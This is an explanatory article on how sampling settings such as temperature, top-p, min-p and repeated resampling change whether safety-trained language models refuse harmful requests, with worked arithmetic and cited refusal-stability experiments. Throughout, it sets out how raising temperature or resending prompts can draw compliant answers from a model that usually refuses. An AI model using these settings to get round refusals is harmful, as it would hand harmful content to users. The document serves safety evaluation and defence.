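# Safety alignment across generation settings as well as prompts

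## How a prompt becomes a response, and what safety training covers

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a large amount of text, then train it again to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse requests that would help someone do harm. The training that produces these refusals is called safety alignment. Like anything else a model writes, a refusal can depend partly on chance, because the model gives a probability for each possible next word and separate software picks one. Whoever runs that software chooses the generation settings, which control how it picks words and how many responses it generates. It can always take the most probable word, draw one at random according to these probabilities, or exclude the improbable words before drawing. It can also generate one response to a prompt or a thousand.

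Generation settings matter to safety because a model may refuse a request under one setting and comply under another. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that changing these settings alone could weaken the refusals of open models (models whose weights anyone can download). *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites that finding as part of the problem its method is meant to solve.

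### From scores to words

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of many thousands. At each step the model takes the prompt plus whatever it has written so far and computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which divides the scores before sampling. Every p_i is greater than zero, however low the score. A temperature of 1 leaves the scores unchanged. Lower temperatures widen the gaps between scores, which concentrates probability on the top token, and higher temperatures narrow the gaps, which makes the probabilities more even.

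To show the arithmetic, suppose a model has a vocabulary of only five tokens. The prompt is a harmful request, and the model is about to produce the first token of its response.

| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 4 | 87.9% | 69.3% | 48.9% |
| Unfortunately | 3 | 11.9% | 25.5% | 29.6% |
| Sure | 1 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 10.9% |
| Here | 0 | 0.03% | 1.3% | 6.6% |
| Purple | −1 | 0.004% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

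"Sorry" and "Unfortunately" open a refusal, "Sure" and "Here" open an answer, and "Purple" stands in for the thousands of tokens that make no sense in this position. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, but raising it increases the combined probability of the two answering tokens, from about 0.25% at temperature 0.5 to 4.7% at 1 and 17.5% at 2.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it picks "Sorry" in every column. With sampling, the software instead draws a token with the listed probabilities, appends it to the text, runs the longer text through the model, and repeats until the model produces an end marker or the response hits a length limit. Greedy decoding should give the same response every time, but this depends somewhat on the software. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, cites work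 by Masoudian and colleagues in which the benchmark scores of three models shifted with the program used to run them, even with greedy decoding.

Most systems that sample also truncate, meaning they remove improbable tokens before the draw and rescale the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. The reason goes back to *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which found that searching for the most probable text produced bland, repetitive writing, while the low end of the distribution was unreliable. The paper therefore proposed sampling only from the top. Several rules now exist for deciding which tokens to keep.

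Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, the five-token vocabulary shrinks to "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" at every temperature, because temperature doesn't change the ranking.

Top-p, which the 2019 paper introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 and temperature 1, the two refusing tokens already hold 94.8% of the probability, so top-p removes all the others. At temperature 2, the first three tokens reach only 89.4%, so top-p also keeps "Here", and the model can again sample either of the two tokens that open an answer.

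Min-p keeps only tokens whose probability passes a threshold, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, define as a base value multiplied by the largest probability at that step. They recommend a base between 0.05 and 0.1. With a base of 0.1, the threshold in the example is 6.9% at temperature 1, and only the refusing tokens pass. At temperature 2 it is 4.9%, which "Sure" and "Here" pass but "Purple" does not. Top-p and min-p agree in this example, but they differ when the model is nearly certain and the temperature is high. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, the next word in a sentence explaining rainbows is "light" with 98.3% probability at temperature 1 but only 34.4% at temperature 3. At temperature 3, top-p leaves "water" and "moisture" among the candidates, while min-p leaves only "light" and "sunlight".

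The order in which software applies temperature and truncation also matters for top-p and min-p, though not for top-k. In the earlier example with p = 0.9 and temperature 2, if the software applies temperature first, four tokens survive and the response opens with "Sure" or "Here" about 18% of the time. If it truncates first, it uses the temperature-1 column, so only the refusing tokens survive and the chance of either opening is zero. According to La Rosa, llama.cpp truncates first by default, whereas Nguyen and colleagues describe min-p in Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM as running after temperature. The same settings can therefore produce different distributions in different programs. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. La Rosa swapped the order on seven models at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0 and found that accuracy changed by at most 4 points, but the tasks were school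 mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and refusals may not behave the same way.

A model's generation parameter space is the set of all settings under which someone might run it. In principle the temperature can be any positive number, but much of that range is useless. Of thirteen open models that La Rosa tested without truncation, six lost between 17 and 38 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. This was mostly because they ran on until the length limit or never stated an answer, not because they chose wrong answers. On the models from this group that were also tested with truncation, every truncation rule recovered accuracy at 1.3. Howard and colleagues point out that this is a problem for safety, because truncation makes high temperatures practical and refusals weaken at high temperatures. A model that produces incoherent text at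 temperature 2 is of little use to anyone, including people with harmful purposes. With a good truncation rule the same model may stay coherent, so it matters whether it still refuses harmful requests.

### Safety training in outline

Safety training usually begins with supervised examples. People, or other models, write refusals to harmful requests, and developers adjust the model's weights so that it gives each written refusal a higher probability, token by token. If x is the prompt and y_1, y_2 and so on are the tokens of the refusal, the training minimises

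−Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

which is small when the model finds every token of the refusal likely. Nothing is drawn at random here. The response is already on the page, the probabilities are normally those at temperature 1, and top-k, top-p and min-p play no part.

A further stage of training uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates responses to a set of training prompts, a second model trained on human preferences scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to innocent ones should both score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has a similar effect without a separate scoring model. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and shifts probability from the rejected response to the preferred one. Howard and colleagues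 name RLHF and DPO as common ways of teaching a model to refuse while aiming to keep it useful for legitimate requests.

Generation settings matter at this stage because they determine how the training responses are sampled. A training run usually samples them all at one temperature, with one truncation rule or none, and the algorithm improves the average score of responses sampled that way. A response that would be rare under those settings but common under others seldom appears, so the scoring model seldom penalises it. In DPO, the relevant settings are those used to generate the preference pairs, perhaps months earlier and with a different model.

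Safety training usually varies prompts far more than generation settings. Developers collect harmful requests on many subjects, reword them, and disguise them as fiction or technical questions. They also add harmless requests that look dangerous so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. Diverse-generation training is the exception, because it draws training responses under many settings. Ordinary safety training still has some effect at settings it did not use, because every setting works from the same scores. Lowering the score of "Sure" makes that token less likely at any temperature, but ordinary training does not include measuring how much less likely it becomes at other settings.

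### The two axes of safety

Safety tests, like safety training, focus mainly on prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluating a model over the distribution of inputs that lead to harmful outputs from evaluating it over the distribution of outputs it produces for any one input. According to the paper, existing evaluations assemble varied prompts or search for adversarial ones, then sample only one or a few outputs for each.

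The second axis needs a quantity to measure. The harmful-response probability is the chance that one response to a given prompt, under given settings, is harmful. Write s for the settings and let J(x, y) equal 1 when a judge, meaning the model or rule that labels responses, marks response y to prompt x as harmful, and 0 otherwise. Then

h(x, s) = Σ_y P_s(y | x) · J(x, y)

where the sum runs over all possible responses and P_s(y | x) is the probability of drawing y. That probability is the product of the next-token probabilities along the response, after temperature and truncation have done their work. Angell and colleagues define essentially the same quantity for a model with its decoding settings held constant. Writing s explicitly makes it plain that a prompt does not have one harmful-response probability. It has one for each setting.

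Even a small h matters when a model receives many queries. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That model produces an average of one harmful output a day, but it would almost certainly get a perfect score on a test that draws one response per prompt.

Coverage is the share of combinations of prompts and generation settings that training or testing has reached. These combinations form a grid with a row for each prompt and a column for each setting. With 300 prompts and 20 combinations of temperature and truncation, the grid has 6,000 cells. A test that runs every prompt under the default settings reaches 300 of them, or 5%. Doubling the number of prompts doubles both the work and the grid, so coverage stays at 5%. The prompt space, the set of inputs a model may receive, is practically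 endless, so a coverage figure always refers to a chosen list of prompts and settings. The figure also counts every setting equally, though a setting that thousands of people use deserves more weight than one nobody uses. Sampling one response per cell may also be too little. If h is 1% in a cell, a single draw will miss the harmful response 99 times in 100.

Published safety tests tend to run each model with only one group of generation settings. The common refusal benchmarks are collections of prompts, and Howard and colleagues note that three of them (JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak) prescribe no decoding procedure that would keep refusals stable as the temperature changes. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of open models, used each model's suggested settings for every dataset. This is sensible if the aim is to test models as most people use them, but it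 meant that one Qwen model ran at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95, another at 0.7 with top-p 0.8, and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B at 1.1. Some of the difference in measured safety between two models could therefore come from the settings.

### Who controls the settings

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose its generation settings. The developer can ship a recommended configuration, but the person with the weights can change any number in it, or may run software with its own defaults. La Rosa found a default temperature of 0.6 in the configuration file of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.8 in llama.cpp, while Mistral suggests 0.15 for its instruct models. A developer who tests only at the recommended temperature doesn't learn how the model behaves at the other temperatures people can choose.

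The provider of a hosted model, which users reach over the internet, runs the software and decides which settings to expose. People using a chat application usually see none of them. Programmers who build on the model have traditionally had more control. The API references of OpenAI and Anthropic both gave 1.0 as the default temperature when La Rosa read them in July 2026, but some newer models restrict whether programmers can change it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, a request to Claude Sonnet 5.5 that sets temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error, and programmers moving from Sonnet 4.6 or earlier have to delete those parameters. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 accept temperature and top-p only when reasoning effort is set to "none", and older GPT-5 models reject both parameters.

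Such limits reduce the range of generation settings a provider has to consider, at least for its own users. If nobody outside the company can change the temperature, a test at the company's chosen temperature covers the only one users can get. The number of samples is harder to restrict. Someone who gets a refusal can send the same prompt again, as often as the provider's rate limits allow, and each attempt draws a new response from the same distribution.

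## Why refusing under one setting does not guarantee refusing under another

In practice, a model that refuses a prompt always has some probability of complying, which is why sending the same prompt again can work. Safety training makes harmful responses rare, but how rare depends on the generation settings.

### Why training leaves harmful responses possible

RLHF usually rewards good responses and charges the model a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, write the objective for a prompt x as

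maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_0)

Here π is the model's distribution over responses, π_0 is the starting model's distribution, r is the reward, and E is the average over responses y drawn from π. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log(π(y)/π_0(y)) over the same responses, and it grows as π moves away from π_0. The positive number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π_0.

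This problem has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof. Fix the prompt, treat each π(y) as a free number, and add a multiplier λ to make the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π_0(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

which rearranges to

π*(y) = π_0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

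where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Physicists call this a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had derived the same form years before language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

The exponential of a finite reward is never zero, so the trained model assigns some probability to every response that the starting model does. The starting model uses a softmax, so it assigns some probability to every sequence of tokens. Even perfect training under this objective therefore leaves every harmful response possible unless its reward is minus infinity.

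The remaining probability can be very small. Suppose the starting model answers a harmful request 20% of the time and refuses otherwise, and that refusals earn a reward of 1 and harmful answers 0. Training multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by exp(−1/β). With β = 0.1, this divides the odds by about 22,000 and reduces the probability of a harmful answer to roughly 0.001%. With β = 0.2, the probability falls to 0.17%. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, as they do in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), the formula implies that training cannot reduce any response's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β).

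Real training stops short of the optimum, and a developer can also leave out the penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, but a softmax with finite logits can only approach that.

### What temperature does to a rare complying start

The objective above scores responses drawn from π, but users get responses drawn after temperature and truncation have changed π. Balashankar and colleagues describe any such procedure as a function that turns one distribution over responses into another, and show that training that ignores the procedure is generally no longer optimal. Their main examples draw several responses and keep one, but temperature creates the same kind of mismatch.

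The effect is easiest to see when the model has only two ways to begin, a refusing token with score z_r and a complying token with score z_c. In the ratio of their probabilities the softmax denominators cancel, which leaves

p_c(T) / p_r(T) = exp((z_c − z_r)/T) = [p_c(1) / p_r(1)]^(1/T)

If a model chooses between only two tokens, one that complies and one that refuses, the odds of complying at temperature T are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. With a larger vocabulary, each token's probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of T = 0.5, which squares the probabilities before rescaling them.

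If a model has a 0.1% probability of beginning to comply at temperature 1, the odds are 1 to 999. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds, which reduces the probability to about 0.0001%. Raising the temperature to 1.5 increases the probability to 1%, and raising it to 2 takes the square root of the odds, which increases the probability to 3.1%.

| Complying start at T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
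|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.000001% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.0001% | under 0.000001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Raising the temperature increases the probability of the rarest response openings by the largest factor. Going from temperature 1 to 2 makes an opening with a 1% probability nine times as likely, and one with a one-in-a-million probability a thousand times as likely. If a developer reduces the probability of a complying opening at temperature 1 from 0.1% to one in a million, that opening becomes a thousand times less likely at temperature 1 but only about 31 times less likely at temperature 2.

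If one choice determines the whole response, sampling at temperature T divides the reward term r/β in the solution for π* by T, as though the developer had trained with a penalty T times as large. A temperature above 1 also flattens the starting model's preferences. At T = 2, the probability of the harmful answer, which training had reduced to 0.001%, rises to about 0.3%.

Lowering the temperature can hide a weak refusal. If a model can start its response only by refusing or complying, greedy decoding (the limit as temperature approaches zero) always picks the more likely start. The model therefore refuses whether its probability of complying at temperature 1 is 0.1% or 40%. At temperature 0.7, the model with the 40% probability starts to comply 36% of the time. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that deterministic runs therefore underestimate rare but dangerous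 completions. They also point out that when two tokens are almost tied, rounding differences in parallel arithmetic can swap their order, so a narrow greedy refusal may not be repeatable.

Higher temperatures don't always make compliance more likely. They move the probabilities of complying and refusing toward an even split, so if the complying token has a 90% probability, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers it to 75%. The average compliance rate over a set of prompts can therefore rise or fall with temperature, depending on how many of them the model would normally answer. Safety still gets worse on the prompts it normally refuses, because compliance becomes more likely on those.

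### How truncation interacts with temperature

Truncation can completely remove a rare complying start, but whether it does may depend on the temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 the first token is a refusing one with probability 99.7% and a complying one with probability 0.3%, and that the software applies top-p 0.95 after temperature. The refusing token alone exceeds the 95% cutoff, so top-p removes the complying token and the model cannot begin by complying. At temperature 2 the probabilities become 94.8% and 5.2%. The refusing token is now just under the cutoff, so top-p keeps both tokens and about one response in 19 begins by complying.

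The complying start has a probability of exactly zero until the temperature reaches about 1.97, when the probability jumps to 5%. A tester who tried temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 1.9 would see no compliance from this start and could easily conclude that temperature made no difference.

Min-p has a similar jump at a different temperature. The same complying start can be sampled again at a temperature of about 2.5 with a base of 0.1, and at about 1.9 with a base of 0.05. Top-k has no jump for any k of 2 or more because it keeps both tokens at every temperature, including the complying start at temperature 1, where its probability is 0.3%.

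Under some newer sampling rules, temperature does not affect which tokens are kept. Top-nσ keeps the tokens whose scores lie within n standard deviations of the highest score. Dividing every score by the temperature scales the gaps and the standard deviation equally, so the same tokens pass. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) proves a similar result for a rule that cuts off the ranked scores at their steepest drop, measured relative to their range and with more weight on drops near the top. Under either rule, a complying start that is excluded at temperature 1 stays excluded at other temperatures, but one that is kept still becomes more likely as the temperature rises.

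With a full vocabulary, the differences between rules are much larger. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, counted the tokens each rule kept while ten open models wrote long texts. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the median from 2 tokens to about 90,000 for top-p 0.9 and from 1 to 14 for min-p 0.1, while the median for top-nσ with n = 1 stayed at 1. The texts were fiction and non-fiction, where many next words are plausible. The first word of a refusal is probably more predictable, so the rules should keep fewer tokens there, but top-p still offers much less protection at temperature 2 than its fixed value of p suggests.

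These numbers are calculated with temperature applied before top-p, as in vLLM. By default, llama.cpp applies top-p first, so a top-p of 0.95 removes the complying start while its probability is still 0.3%, the value at temperature 1, and raising the temperature afterwards cannot restore it. At temperature 2 and top-p 0.95, 5.2% of responses can therefore start by complying in vLLM and none in llama.cpp.

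Truncating before applying temperature only helps with starts that are already below the cutoff at temperature 1. A complying start with a probability of 6% passes top-p 0.95, and a temperature of 2 then raises it to 20%. Roush and colleagues found a similar limit for text quality. When they chose the tokens at temperature 1 and applied temperature afterwards, min-p maintained quality up to temperature 3, but top-p recovered only partly because it already admitted an average of 73 tokens per step at temperature 1.

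### The margin that safety needs

The temperature formula can also be used in reverse, to find how strongly a model must prefer refusing if it is to stay safe at a given temperature. Write Δ for the score gap z_r − z_c. Without truncation, the complying start stays below a limit ε at temperature T only if

Δ ≥ T · ln((1 − ε)/ε)

For a limit of 0.1%, the logarithm is about 6.9, so the gap must be at least 6.9 times T. At temperature 1, the probability of a complying start can be up to 0.8% for a model that will run at 0.7. It must be below about 1 in 32,000 for a model that will run at 1.5 and below about one in a million for one that will run at 2.

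The limit of 0.1% is only an example. Risk grows with the number of samples, so a developer who expects people to resend prompts thousands of times would want a lower limit and therefore a wider gap. At temperature 2, a limit of one in a million requires a gap of 27.6, which corresponds to a probability of about one in a trillion at temperature 1.

Such small probabilities are hard to confirm by sampling at temperature 1. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million responses, none of which begins by complying. At temperature 2 the corresponding limit is 0.1%, so about three thousand such responses are enough.

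Wide margins are also hard to train. With only two tokens, the supervised loss on a refusing start is log(1 + exp(−Δ)), and its slope with respect to Δ is −p_c, where p_c is the probability of the complying start. The gradient therefore shrinks in proportion to that probability. By the time the complying start is down to 0.1%, the gradient is almost zero, but the gap is only half as wide as it needs to be for temperature 2. Under plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, the second half would take about a thousand times as many steps as the first. Real training should do better, since common optimisers rescale small gradients and training on one prompt affects others, but the loss still falls very little as the gap widens further. Reinforcement learning at temperature 1 has a related problem, since it hardly ever samples a one-in-a-million response.

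A developer could lower β instead. In the earlier example, where the starting model answers 20% of the time and the rewards differ by 1, the optimal gap is 1.39 + 1/β. To meet the 0.1% limit, β must be at most about 0.18 at temperature 1 and 0.08 at temperature 2. But a smaller β lets the model drift further on every prompt, including harmless ones, and Balashankar and colleagues argue that the penalty helps preserve the starting model's core capabilities.

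### What the two-token model leaves out

A real model can begin a refusal or a compliant response in many ways, and the effect of a high temperature depends on how probability is spread among them. Suppose again that compliant openings have a total probability of 0.1% at temperature 1, but that a hundred tokens share it equally. At temperature 2, without truncation, their total is 24%, compared with 3.1% for a single token. Min-p with a base of 0.1 would still remove all hundred, while top-p 0.95 would keep about 80. Refusals can be very uniform. Howard and colleagues found that, of the 91 harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, 87 got a response beginning "I'm sorry, but I". If compliant openings are more varied than that, the two-token model understates the effect of temperature.

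Nonsense tokens can reduce the chance of compliance at high temperatures. Suppose that at temperature 1, 100,000 nonsense tokens share 0.01% of the probability and a single complying token has 0.1%. At temperature 2 without truncation, the nonsense tokens take about 75% of the probability and the complying token has only 0.8%. A truncation rule that removes the nonsense tokens but keeps the complying token raises the latter's probability to 3.1%. Roush and colleagues report that without effective truncation, the output is "word salad" from the first paragraph.

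Even after the first token begins a refusal, the model can change course at the next one, and a higher temperature makes this more likely at every position. If each of the first five tokens has a 0.1% chance of leaving the refusal at temperature 1, the total chance is 0.5%, but at temperature 2 it rises to 14%. A response can still refuse after departing from the usual wording. In Howard and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-7B, 43% of the temperature-2 responses to refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, but about half of these still began with a recognised refusal in other words.

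A model can also begin to comply and then recover by refusing. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the optimal policy in token-by-token form, where each token's probability depends on the rewards of the responses that could follow it. Suppose that 10% of the starting model's responses beginning with "Sure" turn into refusals. With β = 0.1 and the same rewards as before, optimal training cuts the odds of "Sure" only tenfold, lowering its probability from 20% to about 2.4%, and relies on later tokens to produce a refusal. At temperature 1, only about 0.04% of responses that begin with "Sure" go on to be harmful. At temperature 2, the probability of "Sure" rises to 14%, and if one later choice decides between recovering and continuing to comply, 2% of those responses continue. The overall chance of a harmful response rises from 0.001% to 0.27%, so the chance to recover has hardly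 helped. Recovery may be even less dependable in real models, because safety training seems to act mainly on the first few tokens.

Temperature acts at every token position, so an answer's probability has to be recomputed one position at a time, as Ansari (2026) explains in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, a study of how models choose random numbers. Applying the odds rule once to the whole response in this example would have given 0.31% instead of 0.27%. Ansari used stored scores to recompute probabilities for 29 combinations of settings, without running the model again for each one. The same calculation would work for a short list of complying openings, but not for every harmful response a model could write.

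Incoherent text makes the theory harder to check against experiments. A garbled response neither refuses nor helps, so the measured effect of temperature depends on how the judge labels it. Howard and colleagues do not count degenerate responses as preserved refusals. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) found that compliance was lowest at the highest temperature tested, 1.0, and suggests that less coherent responses may be why. Compliance could also fall because a higher temperature turns some of the answers the models would give under greedy decoding into refusals.

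## Experiments that change the generation settings

The most direct way to measure the effect of generation settings is to change only the settings, keeping the model and prompts fixed. Larsen tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters this way: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The prompts were 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, in their plain wording. Each model answered every prompt at temperatures 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, without top-p or top-k, using five random seeds at each temperature. (A seed is the starting number for the software's random draws, so changing it usually changes the response.) This produced 20 responses per prompt from each model, or 70,080 in all. A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial help with caveats, or compliance.

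### How often the label changes

Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a prompt's responses that carry its most common label. If n_c is the number of responses with label c, then

SSI = max_c(n_c) / 20

The index measures consistency, not safety, so a prompt scores 1 whether it gets 20 refusals or 20 compliant answers. The lowest possible score is about a third, when the three labels are almost equally common. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if it scores below 0.8, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses have the same label. The flip rate is stricter because it counts every prompt with even one response whose label differs from the others.

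Over all 20 responses, between 18% and 28% of prompts flipped, depending on the model. Flips were also more common at higher temperatures when Larsen compared only the five responses from a single temperature:

| Model | All 20 responses | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
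| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |

Llama's flip rate more than quadrupled between temperatures 0 and 1.0, while Qwen 3's hardly changed above 0.3. The average index within a temperature fell only from 0.977 to 0.942 because most prompts got consistent labels at every temperature.

Many of these flips were between refusing and giving partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average flip rate across the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. So for about one prompt in nine, a model fully complied in some responses and not in others.

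Flips were also concentrated on prompts near the boundary of what models should refuse. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword and found 112 that asked for copyrighted material. Of these, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking prompts and none of the 15 about self-harm. It isn't obvious that a model should refuse to quote a copyrighted passage, and developers may have trained their models less consistently on these requests. Without the copyright prompts, the measured instability would be much lower.

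Larsen also estimated how many responses a tester needs, using Llama 3.1 8B and a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B. The estimate compares the majority label from a few responses with the majority label from all of them. A single response matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but only 90.3% at 1.0. Larsen therefore recommends one response per prompt under greedy decoding, three at temperature 0.3, more than three at 0.7 and 1.0, and ten if the test mixes temperatures. These sample sizes should give at least 97% agreement.

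At 0.7 and 1.0, three responses fell short of 97% and only the full set of five reached it. But the full set was being compared with itself, so the experiment can't establish that five responses are enough. The majority label is also a weak target for a safety test. If a model complies with a harmful request once in twenty attempts, the majority label is still a refusal, and a tester who draws one response will usually match that label and miss the harmful response.

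### Reruns with nothing changed

The seed should make no difference under greedy decoding, yet 5 to 12% of Larsen's prompts flipped at temperature 0. Rounding differences on the graphics processors are one likely cause. Llama gave five identical responses to 73% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18%. The judge gave mixed labels to nine of the 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5's five responses were identical. It ran at its default temperature of 1.0, so the judge's own generation settings caused part of the measured instability.

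Larsen also recalculated the results for Llama and Qwen 2.5 using only responses on which both judges agreed. The flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, though this filter may discard borderline responses that really vary. Noise of this size can't explain Llama's rise from 5.1% to 23.6%. Qwen 3's rise from 12.0% to 18.4% is less certain, especially because Larsen could not check how consistently the judge labelled that model's responses.

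Other reruns of greedy decoding show similar noise. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), repeating a test reproduced between 12% and 58% of responses exactly and changed between 1.0% and 4.3% of the refusal verdicts, though the changes nearly cancelled out in the averages. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) ran the same greedy test twice on four versions of a model, and the two runs ranked the versions differently. One run found 14, 25, 11 and 20 unsafe responses out of 200. Responses to the same prompt typically matched for 400 to 500 characters before a token changed. A difference of a few percentage points between two temperatures is therefore weak evidence of a real effect if it comes from one run of 200 prompts.

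Providers also change how they run models in ways that should not change greedy output. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than generating them one at a time. At temperature 0, the main model should keep a proposed token only if it would have generated the same one. The draft model should then affect only speed, even if it has no safety training.

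*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested speculative decoding with main models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. With strict checking, 90.7% of 2,859 outputs were identical to what the main model wrote alone, and Kadadekar attributes the differences to rounding. Only ten of the 267 outputs that differed had a different safety label. In 25 of 27 comparisons, a statistical test confirmed that the rates with and without speculative decoding were within 3 percentage points. In the other two, both rates were 100%, where the test does not work.

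Kadadekar then trained a draft model to prefer harmful responses. On its own, this model refused 2% of AdvBench prompts, compared with 93% for the original draft model. When paired with the same main model, the two draft models led to identical output on all 4,006 samples. Changing the numerical format of the calculations left only 36 to 53% of outputs unchanged, but no safety rate moved by more than 2.7 points.

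These results suggest that speculative decoding is safe to use at temperature 0, at least for small models running in vLLM. Kadadekar made no claim about higher temperatures, where the concern is greater because some acceptance rules let tokens through more often than the main model would draw them. A further run used a 70-billion-parameter model, but that model wasn't run alone for comparison.

### Why average compliance can fall

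Larsen's most awkward result is the low rate of outright compliance at temperature 1.0, which was 3.0% of responses. The label shares for the four models imply an average of about 6% over all temperatures.

Larsen suggests that incoherent text is the cause. The judge had no label for it, so it had to classify a garbled answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Garbling would also affect compliance more than refusal, because a refusal can be a single sentence, while an answer may run to the 512-token limit and can become garbled at any point.

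Incoherence seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, however. Sampling at temperature 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and La Rosa's clearest losses of accuracy came at 1.3. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in a range extending to 2.0, coherence starts to decline as the temperature rises and soon breaks down at the higher values.

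The copyright prompts support the other explanation, that sampling turned some of the models' usual answers into refusals or partial help. These prompts were 13% of the set and had a compliance rate of 46%, so they probably account for most of the outright compliance in the study.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, measured how the probability of a harmful response to each prompt changes with the generation settings. They reran the 49 settings from Huang and colleagues' experiment on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, using 100 harmful prompts. They drew 49 responses to each prompt under each setting, enough to estimate the probability separately for every combination, and then added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0.

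For the 13B model, the average probability of a harmful response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the probabilities for individual prompts changed a lot. As the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to produce a harmful response, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. The 7B model showed a clearer rise in the average. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the large effect Huang and colleagues reported depended not only on the settings but also on drawing many responses to each prompt and picking one that succeeded.

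A flat or falling average compliance rate does not show that a higher temperature is safe. If a model becomes less likely to quote song lyrics and slightly more likely to help with a serious crime, the average may fall while the risk rises. To detect this, a tester has to estimate the probability of compliance for each prompt. A label for incoherent text would also have helped separate the two explanations of Larsen's result.

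The direction of the average effect also differs between models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, meaning they trained the models further for a particular use. They used two ordinary instruction datasets with the safety questions removed and repeated each run with five seeds. They then tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests at temperatures 0 and 0.7.

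The Llama-based models were always more harmful on average at temperature 0.7, while the Mistral-based ones showed no clear change. Even for Llama, the ranges over the five training seeds overlapped, so a researcher who trained only one model could have found the opposite. In the most extreme case, a fine-tuned Llama fulfilled between 73% and 82% of requests at temperature 0.7, depending on the seed.

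Fraser and colleagues used min-p with a base of 0.1 in every run, so their experiment can't show how much it matters. Min-p has no effect on greedy decoding, but at temperature 0.7 it removes improbable tokens, which may have stopped some responses from starting with compliance. Temperature 0.7 without truncation might have raised harmfulness further.

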